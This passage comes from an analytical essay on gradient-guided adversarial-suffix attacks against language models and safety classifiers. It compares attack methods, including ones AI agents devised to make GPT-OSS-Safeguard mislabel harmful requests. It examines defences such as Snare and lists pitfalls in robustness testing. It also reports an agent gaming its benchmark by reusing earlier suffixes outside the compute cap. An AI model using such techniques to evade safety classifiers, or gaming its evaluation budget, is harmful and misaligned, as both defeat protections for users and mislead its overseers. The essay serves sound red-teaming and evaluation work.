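Another experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The goal was to make it classify harmful requests as safe. The agents developed their methods on one request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others.

| | Loss on training request | Loss on other requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
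| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best method from first agent run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best method from second agent run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

TAO had the lowest loss on the training request and the lowest success rate on the others. Overfitting produces this pattern when a search exploits details of one request that other requests don't share. Overfitting is a different problem from short-sightedness, and lookahead on the same request could hardly have lowered TAO's loss, which was already 0.01.

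*Claudini* does not describe the test clearly enough to show whether the suffixes themselves overfitted. According to the table's caption, the researchers optimised every method on a single request and evaluated it on the others, which suggests that they reused the suffixes. But the budget applies to each attack, and the successful examples all have different suffixes, which suggests a new search for each request. If so, the training request may simply have been easier than the others, and short-sighted selection could explain part of TAO's loss of 1.23.

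On the 40 test requests, the five methods rank in the same order by loss as by success. Loss was therefore a good guide to success once the researchers measured it on these requests. This may be because the target string contained the verdict the attacker wanted, rather than the opening of a longer answer.

The methods' success rates are less certain than their ranking. For each run, the researchers reported whichever of about 100 methods had the highest success rate on the 40 test requests. If 100 methods all had a true success rate of 61% and their results were independent, the best would score about 80% by luck. The agents' methods are closely related, so the real effect is probably smaller. The published figures have also changed. An earlier abstract for *Claudini* gave a best result of 40%, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. The current paper's appendix still gives 40% for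 the method that the table lists at 75%. The agents' methods lead in both versions, but the size of the lead depends on details that changed between them.

One agent also overfitted to the benchmark. Late in the first run, it began trying many random seeds and starting each search from the best suffix of an earlier one. The training loss fell to 0.028, but the changes did not help on other requests. Reusing earlier suffixes also made the computing budgets unequal, because each search benefited from computation that the cap did not count.

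### Ways to escape a stalled search

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. *Claudini* reports that new ideas were rare and were mostly ways to escape a stalled search. These escape methods are closer to restarts than to lookahead, since they change a stalled suffix without predicting which change will lead to a better one.

In the run on random targets, the agent tried several such ideas on top of the same basic method. The table gives each version's lowest loss on the training targets and the number of extra variants in which the agent changed only the settings.

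| | Lowest loss | Extra variants |
|---|---|---|
| Several parallel searches, no added escape rule | 0.116 | 46 |
| Random changes to searches that have stalled | 0.369 | 21 |
| Return to the best earlier state before changing it | 0.899 | 5 |
| Replace the worst parallel search with a copy of the best | 1.573 | 0 |

None of the added escape rules beat the version without one. But the ranking of the versions exactly matches how much each was tuned, so the table can't show which idea is best. A fair comparison would give each version the same number of tuning trials.

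An escape rule may have been more useful against the safeguard model. The best method from the second run repeatedly takes its best suffix, changes a few tokens at random and resumes a greedy search. It can also combine several promising edits in one step, but the researchers did not test the two features separately. In the first run, a similar escape rule reached a loss of 2.125, worse than the 1.188 the agent got by tuning another method.

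### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither project lists TACS, exact lookahead or rollouts among its methods. Their results therefore show that greedy search can miss lower losses, but not whether lookahead would find them with the same amount of computation.

Exact lookahead would start at a large disadvantage. With a batch of 128, Ben-Tov and Sharif's cap would allow only about 15 steps of two-step lookahead, too few to edit each position of a 20-token suffix once.

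TACS would be easier to include, because it estimates future progress from a gradient it has already computed. Ben-Tov and Sharif maintain public leaderboards that accept new methods under the same conditions. Entering TACS with and without its lookahead term, using the same batch size and amount of tuning, would show whether the term lowers the final loss. Scoring both versions on the 100 requests from the second study would show whether a lower loss also makes the suffixes work more often.

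## What a failed greedy attack says about a defence

Developers use suffix searches to test whether a defence works. A success rate of 0% is a reason to trust the defence only if the search failed because the model is robust, meaning that no suffix an attacker could realistically find would work. The search may instead have stalled before it reached a suffix that works, or it may have lowered the loss as intended, but towards suffixes that don't produce harmful answers.

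The circuit-breaker defence shows how easily a tester could pick the wrong explanation for a failed greedy attack. It looked robust against GCG with the usual loss, but much less so when Geisler and colleagues kept the greedy search and changed the loss to score whole answers. So part of the apparent robustness came from the loss.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers met this problem years earlier. Their attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find small pixel changes that make the classifier give a wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to the attacker but leave the classifier easy to fool. Some of the seven included a step with no usable gradient,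 some added randomness, and others used so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Some of the new attacks were simple. A defence might clean up each image with a step that has no derivative. The cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the step as usual but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. Under the new attacks, five of the seven defences left the classifier with an accuracy of 5% or less. One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients trained the classifier on attacked images, and its accuracy stayed at 47%.

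Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients. The table pairs each with a rough equivalent for suffix searches.

| Sign in attacks on images | Rough equivalent for suffixes |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | Short runs succeed more often than long ones |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Random replacements beat GCG's shortlist |
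| Success stays below 100% even with unlimited changes to the image | The search can't produce even a harmless target string |
| Random sampling finds successes that the attack missed | Random suffixes work where the optimised one fails |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise success | Longer suffixes or more steps don't raise success |

A tester should look for these signs on the undefended model too. Random replacements sometimes do nearly as well as the gradient there, so a similar result on the defended model needn't mean that the defence has damaged the gradient. Finding none of the signs doesn't prove robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case.

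A bad gradient should hurt GCG less than it hurts an attack on images, because GCG uses the gradient only to propose edits. But GCG can still stall if the loss has many local minima, and even an accurate gradient doesn't help if minimising the loss leads to the wrong suffixes.

### Testing with attacks built for the defence

Many tests of language-model defences use a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that neither is enough, and that testers should adapt the attack to the defence and give it plenty of computation. Their adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting faults in the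 scoring.

This result is a strong reason to doubt a defence whose only evidence is a failed GCG run. It doesn't show how much of each original failure came from a stalled search and how much from a poor loss, because an adaptive attack can change both. It also doesn't measure the resources needed to break the defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources because they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day.

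Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed adaptive attack is better evidence that a defence works than a failed generic one, but it still covers only the attacks that someone tried.

### A defence that sets traps for the search

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a defence, since renamed Snare, that shapes the loss to try to make the search fail. It fine-tunes the model so that suffixes containing any of 100 rare "trap" tokens have a lower loss than similar suffixes but lead to harmless answers. A greedy search should then keep the trap suffixes and discard better ones. If an attack succeeds anyway, the trap tokens in its suffix should identify it as an attack.

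Snare therefore widens the gap between the loss and the attacker's goal on purpose, which is the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. Two of its four training terms shape the loss directly. If s is a random suffix and s′ is the same suffix with trap tokens substituted, they are

T₁ = max(0, L(s′) − L(s) + 0.42)

T₂ = 2.0 − L(s′)

Training minimises both T₁ and T₂. T₁ reaches zero once the trap suffix's loss, L(s′), is at least 0.42 below the ordinary suffix's loss, L(s). T₂ falls as L(s′) rises, which is meant to stop the trap from becoming a real jailbreak. While L(s) − L(s′) is smaller than 0.42, L(s′) cancels out when the two terms are added. The sum is then 2.42 − L(s), so training raises the ordinary suffix's loss. Once the difference exceeds 0.42, the sum is 2.0 − L(s′), so training raises the trap suffix's loss.

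Together, these two terms raise the loss of all the sampled suffixes and keep the traps slightly below the rest. The traps are meant to mislead the search, while the overall rise in loss makes the target string less likely. A test of Snare needs to separate these effects, because only the effect of the traps depends on fooling the attacker.

One of the other two terms makes the gradient favour trap tokens, so that GCG shortlists them. The second makes the model respond to a trap with a harmless answer that contains no refusal, so attacks that stop as soon as refusal phrases disappear will stop without getting a harmful answer.

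### What Snare's adaptive tests establish

Du and colleagues gave GCG more steps against a version of Qwen-2.5-7B with the defence, and assumed that the attacker knew every trap token.

| Steps | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The loss kept falling without a single success, as would happen if minimising the loss led to the wrong suffixes. But the traps may have contributed little to the failure. In a related test, attackers who knew all the trap tokens excluded them from the search, and none of the final suffixes contained one. If the attacker did the same here, the search failed without selecting any trap tokens.

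It also isn't clear that 0.952 is a low loss, because the formula in the paper is a sum over the target string, but many implementations report a mean per token. If it is a sum, the model writes the whole target with an average probability of at least 39%, and the attacks fail because the target no longer leads to a harmful answer. If it is a mean and the target has ten tokens, a typical probability for the whole string is about 0.007%. The search then never got near its target, either because the model is robust or because the search stalled.

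The budget was smaller than the number of steps suggests. Du and colleagues ran GCG with a batch of 64. If they kept that setting, 4,000 steps score 256,000 candidates, the same as one run of 500 steps with the original batch of 512. In that case, Snare withstood about one standard GCG run per request.

The test of trap knowledge has a similar weakness. GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests, whether the attacker excluded 20% of the trap tokens or all of them. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11% at the 95% confidence level. In the ablation study, which also used 25 requests, GCG succeeded on only four (16%) against the undefended model, so its failures against the defended model reveal little about the defence.

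The ablations also suggest that the traps aren't what stops GCG. With all four terms, 24% of the final suffixes contained a trap token. When Du and colleagues removed T₁, the term that makes traps attractive, the share fell to zero and GCG still never succeeded. Removing any other single term gave the same result, except that in two cases 4% of suffixes still contained a trap. A general rise in the loss or some other effect of fine-tuning could explain GCG's failure. A version trained only on the ordinary instructions that Snare uses to preserve the model's abilities would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablations don't include one.

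The main results, from 100 requests to each of three models, are stronger evidence that Snare does something useful, but they also show that the model isn't robust. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful answer and its suffix contains no trap token. The table separates these two conditions, using their figures pooled across the three models (300 attempts per row).

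| Attack | Harmful answers without Snare | Harmful answers with Snare | Of these, suffixes without a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| GCG with probe sampling | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| JSAA, an annealing search | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| GJO | 208 | 91 | 0 |

Snare cut harmful answers from 53% of attempts to about 8%. The paper's abstract gives a success rate "below 0.01%", but its table gives an average of 0.01, a fraction equal to 1%. The 1% also leaves out the 109 harmful answers whose suffixes contained a trap.

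GJO also selects greedily, but it still got harmful answers for 30% of requests, ten times as many as GCG. Its different loss and prompt were enough to find inputs that GCG had missed. All 91 of its successful inputs contained trap tokens, so its official success rate is zero. A developer could block such inputs by flagging any prompt that contains a trap token. On Vicuna-13B, however, this would also flag at least one in ten pieces of ordinary text.

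Both adaptive tests used only GCG, one of the weaker attacks in the main results, so they don't show what GJO would achieve if it avoided the traps. It might fail if its suffixes worked because of the traps, or it might succeed undetected. Until someone runs that test, the evidence shows that Snare greatly reduces the success of several existing attacks not adapted to it, which is a narrower claim than robustness.

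### When the judge is wrong

A tester who counts successes relies on a second proxy, the judge, whose errors can make a defence look better or worse than it is. AutoDAN, for example, records a success and stops when the answer contains no refusal phrase. Against Snare, between 96% and 100% of the successes it recorded were false, depending on the model. A tester who trusted that rule would conclude that the defence was broken, and an attacker would stop searching too soon.

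The final judge in the Snare experiments may instead undercount jailbreaks. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. A 4 means the answer includes explicitly prohibited content, so counting 4s as well might have produced a higher success rate.

A formatting error can also be scored as a successful attack. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to block one specific kind of harmful help. The classifier reasons through a checklist and answers "yes" or "no" at each stage, and a parser reads the answers. In a random search against it, the score sometimes jumped as though a suffix had fooled the classifier, but in some of these cases the classifier had only produced text in the wrong format. The real system blocks any answer that it can't parse, so these attacks would have failed in use.

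Such errors can mislead a search even when they are rare. When Wang, Hughes and colleagues reran the classifier 256 times with suffixes from one of these jumps, its output failed to parse only twice. Their searches tried 512 candidates at a time. If every candidate had the same failure rate and the failures were independent, each batch would contain about four failures on average and have a 98% chance of containing at least one. A search that keeps the best score would then pick a parsing failure at almost every step.

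One suffix made GPT-3.5 Turbo begin its answer as intended, but none of ten sampled answers gave enough harmful detail to qualify. Human judges made the final assessment, partly because a developer could install an automated grader as a filter and then get a perfect score from that same grader, even if it missed answers that a person would call harmful.

### Faulty implementations and single answers

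A defence can also look robust because the attack software has a bug. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 12 attacks, corrects several errors in earlier implementations of GCG. One error let through suffixes that no user could submit as text, because the last token of the request and the first token of the suffix would merge when the text was tokenized. Earlier filters missed these merges because they checked the suffix by itself. In 3,000 GCG runs, the new filter found unreachable sequences in 94% of runs, though they made up only 2% of all candidates. Together with other corrections to how the software splits and formats text, the new filter raised attack success by up to 28% on some models.

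Errors can also come from the software that generates the answers. Many programs save time by processing several prompts of different lengths at once, which can change what the model writes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard method gave the same answer as processing the prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version in *AdversariaLLM*. The judge may therefore be assessing a different answer from the one a user would get.

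A single answer can miss a suffix that works only some of the time. Most tests use greedy decoding, but deployed models often choose tokens at random. If a suffix produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, greedy decoding may never show it, while ten random answers have a 40% chance of including at least one harmful answer and 100 have a 99% chance. *AdversariaLLM* can sample many answers at every step of a run. It records the computation used for sampling separately from the computation used to find the suffix, which helps distinguish an attack that succeeds through repeated sampling from one that finds a reliable suffix.

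### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a failed attack only if the report includes enough detail to tell a robust model from a stalled search or a misleading loss. Five items matter most:

- The loss and the success rate throughout the run, for both the defended and the undefended model. The report should give the actual losses and say whether they are sums or means. A low loss with no success points to a poor proxy. A high loss leaves open whether the model is robust or the search stalled.
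- The number of restarts and the spread of their final losses. If some runs end much lower than others, the worse ones stalled. If they all end at the same high loss, a different search method should be tried before anyone calls the model robust.
- The computation used, in candidates scored or arithmetic operations as in TROPT, with separate totals for the search and for sampling answers. The number of steps isn't enough, as Snare's batch of 64 shows. Results at several budgets show whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.
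- How the final suffix was chosen, and how many others the tester tried. If only the suffix with the lowest loss was tested, a working one may have gone unnoticed. Testing a sample of the others would show whether the search failed or only the final choice did.
- A judge that played no part in the search, with the number of answers it assessed per suffix and its error rate on a sample checked by people. The sample should include answers that the judge marked as failures, since a strict judge can make a weak defence look robust.
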